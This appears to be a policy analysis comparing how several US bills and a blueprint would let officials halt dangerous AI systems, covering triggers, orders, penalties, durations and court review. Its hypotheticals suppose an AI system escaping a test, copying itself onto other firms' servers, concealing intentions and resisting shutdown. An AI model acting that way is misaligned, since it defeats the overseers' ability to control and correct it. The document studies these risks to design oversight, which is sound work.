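Proving an incident could also be difficult. To show that a system concealed an "intention", the government would need evidence of what the system was aiming at, probably from its internal records. The bill requires a determination but does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. The Secretary must report the basis for the determination to Congress after issuing the order.

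Under the bill, none of the four incidents counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. The exclusion is sensible, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would do so less often if succeeding could bring a shutdown order.

The testing exclusion becomes a problem when a system breaks out of a test, as in the Friday evening example. The government could argue that red-teaming ended when the system left its controlled environment. The company could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. This could easily matter in practice, since TechRepublic links the bill to reports that an OpenAI model exceeded the boundaries of a cybersecurity test. The bill could settle the question by excluding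 only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### A mistaken forecast and a late order

Two invented cases show the harm each design can cause. In one, government testers examine a system halfway through training and find that it correctly answers almost all their test questions about making a dangerous pathogen. An official concludes that the finished system could guide an amateur through the work, and halts the run. Three weeks later, the testers discover that the training data contained the questions, and the system fails when they give it new ones. By then the company has paid for thousands of idle chips and a rival has released its product first.

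If an order can rest on a prediction of harm, an official acting in good faith can order an unnecessary halt. The error is hard to detect because, when no disaster follows, the official can credit the halt. Requiring the official to identify the tests that support the finding would help, since other experts could then repeat them.

In the other case, a power company uses a released AI system to balance a regional grid. On Monday, engineers discover that the system misreads certain sensors in extreme heat and will cut power to the wrong districts. Forecasters expect a heatwave on Thursday, but the managers doubt the engineers and leave the system running. The system accepts instructions, hides nothing and pursues the goal its operator gave it, so no covered incident has yet occurred under the AI Kill Switch Act. On Thursday the power fails and 12 people die. The Secretary of Homeland Security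 can order a shutdown only then, three days after the engineers' warning.

The FRONTIER Act would not allow an order here either, even though its trigger is forward-looking. A grid error does not count as help with a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the system has not evaded anyone's control. The Secretary of Commerce could not make the finding even if 500 deaths were expected on Thursday. A drafter could cover more cases by combining the two designs. Resisting shutdown or escaping from a test would justify a short order without any forecast of harm. In all other cases, the official would need a written forecast of severe harm, but that harm could come from any cause.

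### Threats that outrun the standards

ARI's blueprint reserves the emergency power for "when an imminent threat outruns the standards in force", meaning the federal safety standards that each developer's framework would have to meet. An official would have to show that a threat is imminent and that the standards do not address it. Some of the evidence would come from government examiners, who would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the standards nor the developer's framework addresses.

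Requiring a gap in the standards discourages officials from using emergency orders to bypass ordinary rules. But the requirement could also block a needed order when a developer ignores a suitable standard. Suppose a framework obliges the developer to stop training if a system tries to copy itself, and the developer continues after the system does so. The developer's lawyers could argue that the standards already cover this danger, so there is no gap. ARI would ordinarily have to rely on enforcement, which may be too slow. The statute should therefore allow an emergency order when a developer breaches a standard and severe harm is imminent.

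ARI sets a standard of proof, "substantial evidence", but applies it when a court decides whether to uphold an order, not when the official signs it. The blueprint gives no figure for "severe harm". Its list of risks includes large-scale influence operations, which might change an election without killing anyone or damaging property. The FRONTIER Act's definition would not cover such operations, and a drafter working from the blueprint has to decide whether an emergency order should cover them.

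In the blueprint, ARI also thinks further development or deployment should halt while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, even if no harm is imminent. An official with too little evidence for an emergency order could get a similar result by disputing a safeguard, so the statute would need to specify who can raise a dispute and on what grounds.

### Systems in training and systems in use

A trigger is useful only if the halt clause covers the system that meets it. The model bills differ most on whether that clause covers systems a company has not yet released.

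| Text | System still in training | System used only inside the company | Released system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Yes, through a power to stop actions related to frontier AI | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 bill | Unclear; the announcement mentions only deployment permits | Unclear | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, with some doubt early in a run | Yes | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
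| ARI's blueprint | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Coverage of unreleased systems matters because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, a company usually runs its most capable models internally before it sells them. ARI adds that there is already evidence of internally deployed models reaching dangerous capability thresholds before release.

The FRONTIER Act's definitions leave some doubt about whether an order can issue while a model is still being trained. A frontier model is one that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations and is "made available or used" in commerce. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and the system shows dangerous abilities a sixth of the way through. The developer could argue that no frontier model exists yet. But Section 8 covers "development", and the Act counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier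 model, so a court would probably side with the Secretary. ARI's definition avoids the argument by including a model "undergoing training intended to use" that much computing power.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold may also become less suitable over time. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations, but the Act allows the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold. Canary proposes a power to lower it instead. ARI would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test based on models' capabilities.

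The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company that makes its technology available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that had never sold anything could therefore train a very dangerous system and remain outside the Act. The Act is less clear about an unreleased system at an established company. The company's older products might bring it under the Act, and the unreleased system might then count as covered technology if the computing power used to develop it cost more than $100 million. But the company could argue that the Act covers only the technology it sells.

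The measures the Act names (stopping a system from producing outputs, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down) mostly suit a system already in use. The list is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could try to order a halt to training. A drafter who wants that power should add training and internal use to the order clause and drop the requirement that the company already sell the system.

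## What an order can require and how it is enforced

The 2024 bill gives officials a long, open-ended list of measures to choose from when writing an order, and the government's own officers could carry out several of them. The two House bills let the government instruct a company and punish it for disobeying.

### The measures in the 2024 bill

In thezvi's summary, section 16 names six measures and ends with a catch-all. From mildest to most severe, they are:

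- Requiring safety precautions while work continues. The bill's permit rules suggest what these might be: outside audits, penetration tests (in which hired experts try to break into a system), limits on computing power, and watermarks.
- Suspending permits. The four permits are separate, so an official could withdraw a product from its users without interrupting the company's next training run.
- Stopping particular actions related to frontier AI. This could reach a company with no permit to suspend, such as one that never applied.
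- Limiting access to hardware. The government could tell a data centre to stop serving a developer, which would work even if the developer refused to cooperate.
- Seizing model weights. The company could not run the model unless it had kept another copy, and the government would have to protect the copy it took from thieves.
- Imposing a general moratorium. Every frontier developer would have to stop, including those whose systems had caused no concern.
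- Taking any other action that the Administrator considers necessary against an imminent major security risk.

On thezvi's reading all of these follow a presidential declaration, while Chilson says the Administrator could impose the industry-wide halt alone.

The catch-all covers only further actions that are "consistent with this statutory scheme". Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. But under section 6 of the bill, the Act "shall be interpreted broadly", which would push a judge toward a wider reading. A drafter who wants to keep some flexibility could allow unlisted measures only if they are no more severe than the listed ones.

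Limiting access to hardware depends on knowing where it is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats location as essential and proposes that manufacturers and distributors help authorities track past, current and future shipments of AI chips. The 2024 bill would create a registry. Chilson objects in *Reason* that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. His objection has some force, because nobody trains a frontier system on one chip. A registry with a threshold of a few hundred chips would still reveal the large clusters that an emergency order is likely to target.

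A registry would be less useful if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. Robins raised this possibility in 2024, citing a recent Google paper, and thezvi agreed that it would make every option worse. But thezvi expected the method to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time.

### Seizure, destruction and federal officers

Chilson's account of the emergency powers is much more alarming than thezvi's. He quotes the bill on "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and on taking "full possession and control" of places or equipment, which is good evidence that the government could occupy a data centre. His claims that the government could destroy hardware and software, and that the Administrator could direct federal officers, are less well supported because he makes them in his own words. thezvi mentions seizing weights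 but not destroying anything.

Anyone borrowing from section 16 should therefore look for any power to destroy and decide whether to keep it. That power could be useful in the Friday evening example, where deleting the escaped copies may be the only way to stop them. But destroying every copy would remove the best evidence of what went wrong, and the company could not recover its property if the order proved to be a mistake. A better rule would let officials delete running copies while keeping one offline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must similarly preserve the model's weights and telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did.

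The power to take control of a building has a stronger justification. Under both House bills, a company that ignored an order on Friday evening could keep its machines running until a court intervened, and perhaps longer, whereas federal marshals could turn them off that night. But most companies will obey a lawful order, and armed officers in a data centre could easily damage equipment or cut off unrelated customers. The statute could allow physical control only when a company has refused an order or cannot carry it out, and only over the machines named in the order.

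The Administrator would also have broad powers to gather evidence. Chilson lists subpoenas, compelled testimony and raids, including for what the bill calls "proactive" investigations. These powers would help officials check whether a company had obeyed an order. A raid to enforce an existing order needs less justification than one to look for possible problems, and a drafter can allow the first kind without the second.

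The Center for AI Policy announcement mentions no emergency measures or penalties, so it is unclear how much of this list the 2025 bill kept. The bill did keep some requirements that would support a halt. Data centres would have to meet minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity and verify their customers' identities, so officials could find out whose system was running on a particular cluster.

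### Matching the order to the danger

Because nobody can predict every AI emergency, an open-ended list of measures makes it less likely that an official will lack the one that would work. A graduated response sets out steps from mild to severe and ties them to the threat, so the official has to consider whether something less than a shutdown would be enough.

The AI Kill Switch Act contains the more detailed graduated scheme. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists these steps:

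- slowing the system down, restricting who can use it, or reducing its computing power;
- disabling or restricting a particular capability;
- suspending the system;
- shutting it down;
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

A shutdown can itself be dangerous. If a hospital uses an AI system to schedule emergency surgery, cutting it off without a replacement could harm patients within hours. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the order clause does not repeat this requirement. The clause does require the company to tell operators and users about the order as soon as practicable, but that notice may arrive after the system has gone down. Where there is time, the Secretary should have to arrange a backup before the shutdown.

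The graduated scheme is also less binding than its sponsors suggest. Rep. Lieu's office says the bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut" down their systems. The bill's text lists throttling only among the measures that the Secretary must consider requiring. A Secretary could consider the whole scheme, reject it, and still comply with the Act. Companies would then have to be able to cut off users and shut systems down, but not to slow them.

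The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce write a very narrow order, though it doesn't set out a graduated series of measures. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order can cover part of a developer's work or particular users, purposes or ways of accessing the model. It can also be conditional. For example, the Secretary could allow training to continue only while the machines are disconnected from the internet. Each order must include a timetable, so the developer might have to disconnect the machines within an hour but have a day to move its customers to another model.

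This kind of precision would have been useful in June 2026, when the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the government's aim as controlling specific kinds of dangerous output, such as material that could help an adversary with a cyberattack. It asked whether that concern justified a blanket ban on foreign access, and warned that in the long term the restrictions would make it very difficult for American companies to recruit foreign talent. An order against only the dangerous uses would have avoided much of this harm if the company could reliably block them, which is a lot to assume. Anthropic responded to the actual restrictions by suspending access for everyone, and a company that cannot separate the restricted users or uses from the rest may respond to any narrow order in the same way.

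### Whether the order must be the narrowest that would work

None of the three texts expressly requires the least restrictive measure that would work. In thezvi's summary of the 2024 bill, the closest language is the word "necessary" in the catch-all, and the Administrator decides what is necessary.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a weaker test, requiring action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Suppose a fault in the payment tool of a system used by millions of people causes $200 million in damage, and disabling that tool would end the danger. Shutting down the whole system might still be proportionate to a loss that large, even though the problem required far less.

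Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must describe any corrective action that would remove the risk, but can issue an order whether or not such a fix exists. Once the order is in force, the Secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could therefore ask on the first day to resume the harmless part of its work, but it would have to stop that work first.

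A strict least-restrictive rule is risky because an official may not know at the start which measure will work. In the Friday evening example, the official could order the company to disconnect the training cluster but let the run continue. If the system had already found another way out, the mistake might be impossible to correct. A better rule would require the narrowest measure that the official reasonably believes will work in the time available, and a narrower order as soon as better information supports one. The official could then still order a full shutdown on Friday night, but could not keep the company's unrelated products offline on Monday just because nobody had checked them.

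### A working means of shutdown

A halt order has little effect if the company cannot carry it out. An AI system may run in several data centres at once, inside other companies' products, and on machines that the developer rents, so shutting it down requires technical preparation.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires this preparation. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary must issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to carry out every measure named in the order clause, from suspending a single account to shutting the whole system down. The ability to suspend particular accounts makes a narrow order possible.

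The Act does not explicitly require anyone to test the mechanism before an emergency. After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, but by then it is too late to discover that the mechanism doesn't work. The Secretary must also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down within 180 days, which could be three months after the mandatory rule is due. The Act would be stronger if companies had to hold regular drills, report how long each shutdown took, and fix any failure before the next drill.

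California's SB 1047 would have required cloud computing providers, as well as developers, to build a kill switch, Chilson reports in Reason. He presents this as an example of overreach, but the second switch would be useful if a system had interfered with its developer's controls or the developer refused to shut it down. The firm that owns the machines might still be able to cut the power or the network connection.

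The 2024 bill relies on permit reviewers to judge each company's shutdown plans. In thezvi's reading, these plans are only factors in a score, so a company with a poor shutdown plan might still get a permit by scoring well on other factors. He would turn more of the factors into firm requirements. Shutdown is a good candidate, because a strong cybersecurity plan doesn't make up for being unable to turn the system off.

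In the Friday evening example, even an excellent mechanism would let the company stop its own training run but probably not control the copies on other firms' servers. Those firms would usually want to delete the copies if they knew about them, so an emergency order should require the developer to share whatever information would help others find and remove its system. The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice to operators and users, which wouldn't ordinarily include a firm whose servers the system has broken into.

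### Penalties for defiance

The 2024 bill has the harshest penalties. According to thezvi, anyone who ignores an emergency order and fails to take steps within their power to comply commits a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. He thinks this is probably acceptable because the government would have to prove that the person knowingly broke the rules or openly defied them. He is less comfortable with a decade in prison for an engineer who disregards a permit condition, and hopes prosecutors would pursue the managers instead.

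The phrase "within their power" protects an employee who has no access to the controls. It may also protect a company that never built a way to stop its system, because the company could argue that it did everything it could to follow the order. The felony therefore works properly only if there is also a separate duty to maintain a means of shutdown.

thezvi also noticed an odd incentive. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison, but training after the agency has rejected an application is a felony. A reckless developer might decide that it is safer never to apply. That would weaken the emergency power as well, because officials can't serve an order on a developer they don't know about.

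Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that violates the emergency provisions faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The Secretary can impose the fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider factors such as the company's culpability and its efforts to comply. The Secretary can also ask the Attorney General to sue. The Act has no criminal penalties of its own.

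Whether the maximum fine of $20 million a day would deter a company depends on its revenue. A firm at the Act's $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. A firm that earned $36.5 billion a year would take in $100 million a day and could treat the fine as a business expense. Setting the maximum as a share of revenue would make it a similar deterrent for both.

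The Act also does not count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a late form or a faulty log. But a kill switch that fails when an order arrives is also a technical defect, so the company could have a month to repair it without penalty while the dangerous system stays on. One sentence excluding emergency orders from the grace period would solve the problem.

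The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum civil penalty of $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A person who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. Because this covers directing others, prosecutors could charge an executive who told staff to carry on, which addresses thezvi's worry about the engineer.

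In an emergency, injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, may be more useful than fines. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, if the Attorney General shows the federal court in Washington that someone has violated an order or is about to, the court must order compliance, without the usual proof that the government would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A company that defied the court would risk being held in contempt. An injunction could still take a day or more, but it is likely to stop the machines much sooner.

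Section 8 lacks the on-site check found in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Under Secretary can demand a special assessment from a private auditor after a serious incident, but only for very large developers. For other developers, the government might have to rely on the company's word that it had obeyed an order. That Act's inspection clause could be added to section 8 with few changes.

### Copies that nobody can recall

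A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which is often called open-source or open-weight release. People can then run the model on their own machines and modify it. An order can make the developer take down the download page, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

Section 8 of the 2024 bill requires permit reviewers to consider both the benefits of open development and the risk that an open-source system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if it later proves dangerous. It forbids automatic decisions either way. thezvi thinks this is incoherent. An open-weight developer can't monitor the system, shut it down or prevent harmful changes, so in his view it would fail most of the bill's own tests for deployment. He concludes that publishing the weights of a high-concern system would have to be illegal.

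The government's last chance to stop an open-weight model comes before publication. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a significant change that calls for a risk assessment, but it lets the developer publish the accompanying report at the same time. By the time an official has read the report, thousands of people may have copies of the model. Requiring notice a few weeks before release would give the Secretary a chance to act, while still allowing open release.

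The FRONTIER Act extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This stops a company from making a small change and calling the result a new system. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It probably doesn't bind someone with no connection to the developer who has already downloaded the weights and works alone.

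The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover open-weight developers. A company falls under the Act if it offers its technology through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, and a file that people download and run themselves is arguably none of these. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and consider how companies make weights available, so a later rule could cover these developers.

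Some control remains after a model is released, because running the largest models takes expensive hardware that many people who download them will rent from cloud providers. The 2024 bill's power to limit access to hardware could reach those providers. Neither House bill clearly could, unless the provider was a covered company or was working with the developer. An order limiting access to hardware would leave many copies of the model in circulation, but it could slow the most demanding uses while others repaired whatever the model was attacking.

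### Developers abroad

American officials cannot enforce a halt order against a laboratory whose staff and machines are all in another country. The FRONTIER Act makes evasion harder for American companies by binding their affiliates, so a company could not lawfully hand a suspended training run to its foreign subsidiary. The AI Kill Switch Act's order clause refers only to the covered company and would benefit from similar wording. Neither approach gives officials leverage over a developer that does no business in the United States.

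In August 2026, a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reported that Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were quickly catching up with American ones, and that officials were debating whether to restrict them. Such a model poses both problems, because its developer is abroad and anyone can download it.

In the LessWrong discussion of thezvi's post, a commenter argued that these limits undermine the whole bill. The commenter compared a national halt to American efforts to restrict gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or other organisms in ways that can make them more dangerous. The commenter argued that if the United States bans this research, scientists can do the same experiments in Norway or Wuhan, and the world is no safer. Because the commenter accepted that advanced AI might kill everyone, they wanted a worldwide agreement and a serious role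 for American diplomats, neither of which appeared in the bill.

Another participant replied that America sets trends and that many countries would copy its rules. The commenter doubted that hostile governments such as North Korea's would do so. The doubt seems justified, since a rival government that sees AI as a source of power has an obvious reason to keep developing it while American companies pause.

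The objection that a domestic halt won't stop foreign laboratories applies to some orders much more than others. If an American system is copying itself onto other firms' servers, shutting it down removes an immediate danger, and leaving it running would do nothing to prevent a laboratory in another country from building something equally dangerous next year. Even under a perfect treaty, each government would need some legal means of stopping a project on its own territory.

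The objection is much stronger against a general moratorium. A six-month halt would stop careful American companies along with careless ones, and foreign developers could use the time to catch up. If they took fewer precautions, the halt might increase the overall risk. The statute could reduce this danger by requiring the President to open talks with the other main AI powers as soon as a moratorium begins. It could also require the President to explain to Congress why a domestic halt would still reduce the risk if those governments refused to join.

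## How long an order lasts and who can extend it

Published accounts of the 2024 bill differ on whether it allows a two-month or a six-month moratorium. The longer one would cost American companies far more. The accounts also don't make clear whether an official could restart the period once it ended.

### Two months, six months or a year

Chilson wrote in Reason that a halt ordered by the Administrator alone could last six months. Green-Lowe replied on 8 July 2024 that Chilson had inflated the period, and that the powers "would lapse after 2 months without presidential approval". On thezvi's reading, section 16 lets the President declare an emergency for up to a year, and anything longer requires Congress.

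All three figures could be correct if they describe different stages. The Administrator's order might last two months alone and six months with the President's approval, while a declared emergency could last a year. Chilson would then be wrong only in saying that the Administrator could extend the order to six months without the President. But neither Green-Lowe nor thezvi mentions a six-month stage, so Chilson may have misread the section. He may instead have read a different version. The Center posted the bill a month before its public launch, and the faulty cross-reference in section 6 suggests that someone renumbered the sections at some point.

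Green-Lowe's figure deserves more weight because his group wrote the text. But he gave it in a short letter answering a critic, and the letter's claim about weather forecasting fits poorly with thezvi's section-by-section reading. Anyone borrowing the clause should confirm the period in section 16.

In the letter, Green-Lowe indirectly supports Chilson's claim that the Administrator could order a halt alone, since a power that lapses without presidential approval must be able to start without it. Green-Lowe also does not dispute the claim that such a halt could cover the whole industry.

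For an order signed on 1 January, the sequence would look like this:

| Date | What happens | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The Administrator orders a halt | Chilson; Green-Lowe by implication |
| About 1 March | The order lapses unless the President has approved it | Green-Lowe |
| About 1 July | The Administrator's halt ends, with no presidential approval needed before then | Chilson, disputed by Green-Lowe |
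| Up to a year after a presidential declaration | The emergency ends unless Congress extends it | thezvi |

If the President's year begins with the declaration, a President who declared an emergency on the last day of the Administrator's two months could keep the industry closed for 14 months before Congress had to act, or 18 months on Chilson's figure. The maximum would be 12 months if the year were counted from the first order.

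On thezvi's reading, the emergency ends unless Congress votes to extend it. This limits the President, who would need to persuade legislators to support a longer halt.

### Whether an official can start again

None of the three accounts mentions a rule against repeating an order. If no such rule exists, the Administrator could let an order lapse on 1 March, sign an identical one on 2 March, and never need the President's approval.

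When Congress disapproves an agency's rule, federal law restricts the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. According to thezvi, the bill would treat a new rule as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20 per cent. He defends much of the surrounding section but calls this provision "clearly shenanigans" and would remove it. The provision applies to regulations, not emergency orders, but if a court applied the same test to orders, the Administrator could restart a halt by changing a computing limit by 20 per cent.

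An Administrator could also replace an expiring order with a regulation, which has no automatic end date. New rules normally wait 60 days to take effect, as thezvi understands the law, but the bill lets the Administrator skip the wait to reduce or contain a major security risk. Chilson writes in Reason that the bill also makes rules difficult to "weaken or loosen". Turning a temporary restriction into a rule is reasonable if the emergency exposed a missing safety standard, but not if the Administrator does it to get around the President's refusal to approve the order. A statute could allow the quick rule but end it after six months unless the agency had by then taken public comments and adopted it in the ordinary way.

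The Center for AI Policy's announcement of the 2025 bill gives no duration for an order, renewal rule or final limit. The two-month limit from 2024 may not have carried over.

### Forty-five days, then ninety at a time

The FRONTIER Act sets its periods in much more detail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to apply for an expedited hearing. If it doesn't apply, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a final order after those 10 days. If it does, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order then lapses seven days after the decision or at the end of the 45 days, whichever comes first.

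Applying early can therefore shorten the halt. A developer that applies on day 1 must get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse by day 38. One that waits until day 10 might not get a decision until day 40, and the 45-day limit would then leave the Secretary five days to sign a final order.

Once the provisional order lapses, the Secretary can no longer issue a final one, and can issue a second provisional order against the same or substantially similar activity only if the facts are "materially different". Section 8 also prevents every other federal official, including the President, from using another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to section 8. If the Secretary's staff finished the written finding on day 46, the company could lawfully restart a system that the finding described as an imminent danger.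 The strict deadline gives the department a strong reason to work quickly, but the public bears the risk if the department misses it. Allowing a judge to extend a provisional order once, by a week, would reduce that risk without inviting long delays.

The rule against repetition is the strongest in any of these texts, but it only requires the new facts to be materially different from those behind the earlier provisional order. Testing during a halt will usually produce further evidence, which might meet that test. If a final order later lapsed, the Secretary could arguably use that evidence to begin again with a provisional order, even though the department had known about it for months. The rule should instead require the new facts to be materially different from everything the Secretary knew when the last order ended.

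A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, but must make a new written finding each time, based on the facts at that point. Those facts can be the same as before, since a model that could help someone make a nerve agent in April can probably still do so in July.

The Act sets no maximum number of renewals. The provisional order and the first final order could together last 135 days, and three full 90-day renewals would take the halt past a year without any vote in Congress. If any dangerous ability that a model already has counts as a "present" risk, the Secretary could renew the order for as long as the model exists, which would amount to a permanent ban.

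The duty to lift an order is the main protection against this. The Secretary must lift restrictions that are no longer needed. The Secretary must also state in every order the criteria for ending it, and rescind the order once the developer meets them. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days. After a refusal, the Secretary can summarily reject another application unless it rests in substantial part on facts that are new or were not reasonably available before.

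The protection depends heavily on how the Secretary writes the criteria. A company can plan how to meet a requirement to delete every copy outside its own network and pass two independent inspections, but not a requirement to show that its system is "safe", because no agreed test would prove that. Section 8 would be stronger if it required criteria that an outside inspector could check.

### What changed between June and July

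The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a 269-page text whose requirements for frontier developers covered disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, none of which is a power to halt a system.

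*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July bill as the core of the June draft without the sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research. The post calls both visibility bills, but says that "this time visibility comes with a big stick attached". The 45-day and 90-day periods therefore seem to be new in July, like the emergency power, rather than replacements for periods in the June draft.

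The June draft's transparency and audit requirements and its freeze on the broadest state powers would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The summary of the July bill from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists no such expiry. The Secretary would keep the emergency power until Congress repealed it, although each order would end after 45 or 90 days.

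An expiry date for the power itself would make Congress examine how successive Secretaries had used it. But the power could also lapse during an emergency because Congress was busy with something else. A statute with such a date should at least let existing orders run to their own end dates.

The July bill also makes one official, the Secretary, responsible for every extension. In June, the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) defended a role for state attorneys general in enforcing the draft, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". But no state official can extend a halt order, so it ends if the Secretary opposes renewal or the department misses the date.

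### An order with no end date

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, sets no time limit on an order, so it has no renewal procedure. It also does not require the Secretary of Homeland Security to lift an order once the danger has passed.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order. The Secretary has five days to respond, and the request is refused if no response comes. The order stays in force throughout, and the company has 60 days from the order to challenge it in court. If the company instead accepts the order, spends four months repairing its system and passes every test the government sets, both deadlines will have passed, and the Act gives it no procedure for asking to restart.

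The event-based trigger makes this omission worse, because the incident will still have occurred no matter how thoroughly the company repairs the system. An event-based clause therefore needs a fixed end date more than a forward-looking one does.

The Act may limit how long an order lasts by accident, because its $500 million revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. If an order kept a product offline for all of 2028, the company would earn nothing from it that year and could argue in January 2029 that the Act no longer covered the company. The order might then end without anyone having checked the system. The Act should keep a company bound by an existing order even if its revenue falls.

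| Text | First period | Extension | Final limit | Second order on the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Two months (Green-Lowe) or six (Chilson) | Presidential approval, or an emergency of up to a year | Congress must agree to more than a year | No bar in the published accounts |
| 2025 bill | None given in the announcement | None given | None given | None given |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | A 90-day final order, then renewals of up to 90 days | None | Barred for provisional orders; allowed for renewals |
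| AI Kill Switch Act | No limit | Not needed | None | No bar |

### How short is too short

A short time limit restrains an official who wants to use a halt to punish a company, because the official soon has to justify the halt again. But the halt may also expire before anyone has worked out whether the system is safe.

A similar argument arose over the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Akin Gump reports that earlier drafts would have given the government access to certain frontier models for 90 days before release, and that the final version cut this to 30. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* says that 30 days may seem too long to companies competing for customers and may be too short for adequate testing. The law firm doesn't say how many days would be enough. Testing after an emergency can focus on a known fault, which should save time, but the system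 being tested has already behaved in ways its developers didn't expect.

In the Friday evening example, suppose the engineers need two weeks to trace how the system escaped, two weeks to repair it and three weeks to test the repair. They would finish on day 49, four days after a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapsed. The Secretary could continue the halt with a final order, but only by finding that the system still posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unfinished tests might not support that finding, and the company could then restart.

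A rule that kept the system off until the company proved it safe would have the opposite fault, since inconclusive tests could keep a harmless system off for years. In his comments on permit appeals, thezvi thinks the 2024 bill gives companies too many chances to overturn a refusal, when the top priority should be never to let a model be trained or released in error. His argument is persuasive for a system that has already escaped or resisted shutdown, and its developer should have to show that it has fixed the problem before restarting. The argument is weaker when the halt rests on a forecast, which may be as mistaken as the one based on leaked test questions. In that case the government should have to justify each extension.

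Permits make a short limit less risky. Under the 2024 bill, a company whose halt had lapsed would still need permits for a high-concern system. The panel would have 60 days to decide, about as long as the Administrator's order would last by Green-Lowe's account, so it might reach a decision just as the order ended. It might also be late, since thezvi notes that the bill allows for the agency lacking the capacity to decide in time. The FRONTIER Act has no permits, so once an order lapses the company can resume work without permission.

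Companies can also take advantage of a short limit by stalling. The developer usually controls the system, the logs and the staff who understand them, and delaying access for three weeks uses up almost half of a 45-day order. The FRONTIER Act's lapse rule does not stop the count during such delays, and it should. A long limit encourages delay by the government, because an agency with six months has little reason to start testing in the first week.

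ARI's blueprint suggests another way to decide when a halt should end. It allows a halt only when existing standards don't adequately address the threat, so an order loses its justification once the regulator adopts one that does. But writing a standard can take years, so the order would also need a fixed time limit.

It is harder to decide how long an industry-wide moratorium should last, because there is no single system for engineers to repair and test. Before the first period begins, the President should have to state what the government expects to learn or build during the halt, such as a reliable test for a newly discovered danger. Congress could then judge a request for more time against that statement.

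## Review by courts and Congress, and compensation

A time limit eventually ends a mistaken halt, but a company losing customers every day will want the order overturned sooner. The drafts differ sharply on whether a judge can overturn it in the first days, when the government usually has the least evidence.

### Challenging a halt under the 2024 bill

The 2024 bill allows appeals of permit decisions, first to a board that may consider the matter afresh and then to the courts. thezvi's summary of the emergency section mentions no appeal. If the President suspended a company's permit, the company could ask the board to treat the suspension like a permit refusal, but the board might conclude it has no power over emergency orders. A company that never held a permit would have an even weaker case.

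Without an appeal in section 16, a halted company would have to rely on general law. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside final agency action that is arbitrary or unlawful, and it would probably cover an order that the Administrator signed alone. It would not cover an order from the President, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the Act. The company could still argue that the President had violated the Constitution or gone beyond section 16, but a judge would be much less likely to examine the evidence. The order would stay in force unless the judge paused it, and the judge would have no deadline for deciding.

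According to thezvi's summary, the President declares the emergency and can then seize model weights or impose a general moratorium. The harshest measures could therefore receive the weakest review. A drafter could avoid this by having the President declare the emergency but the Administrator sign each order, and by including an explicit right to challenge the order in court.

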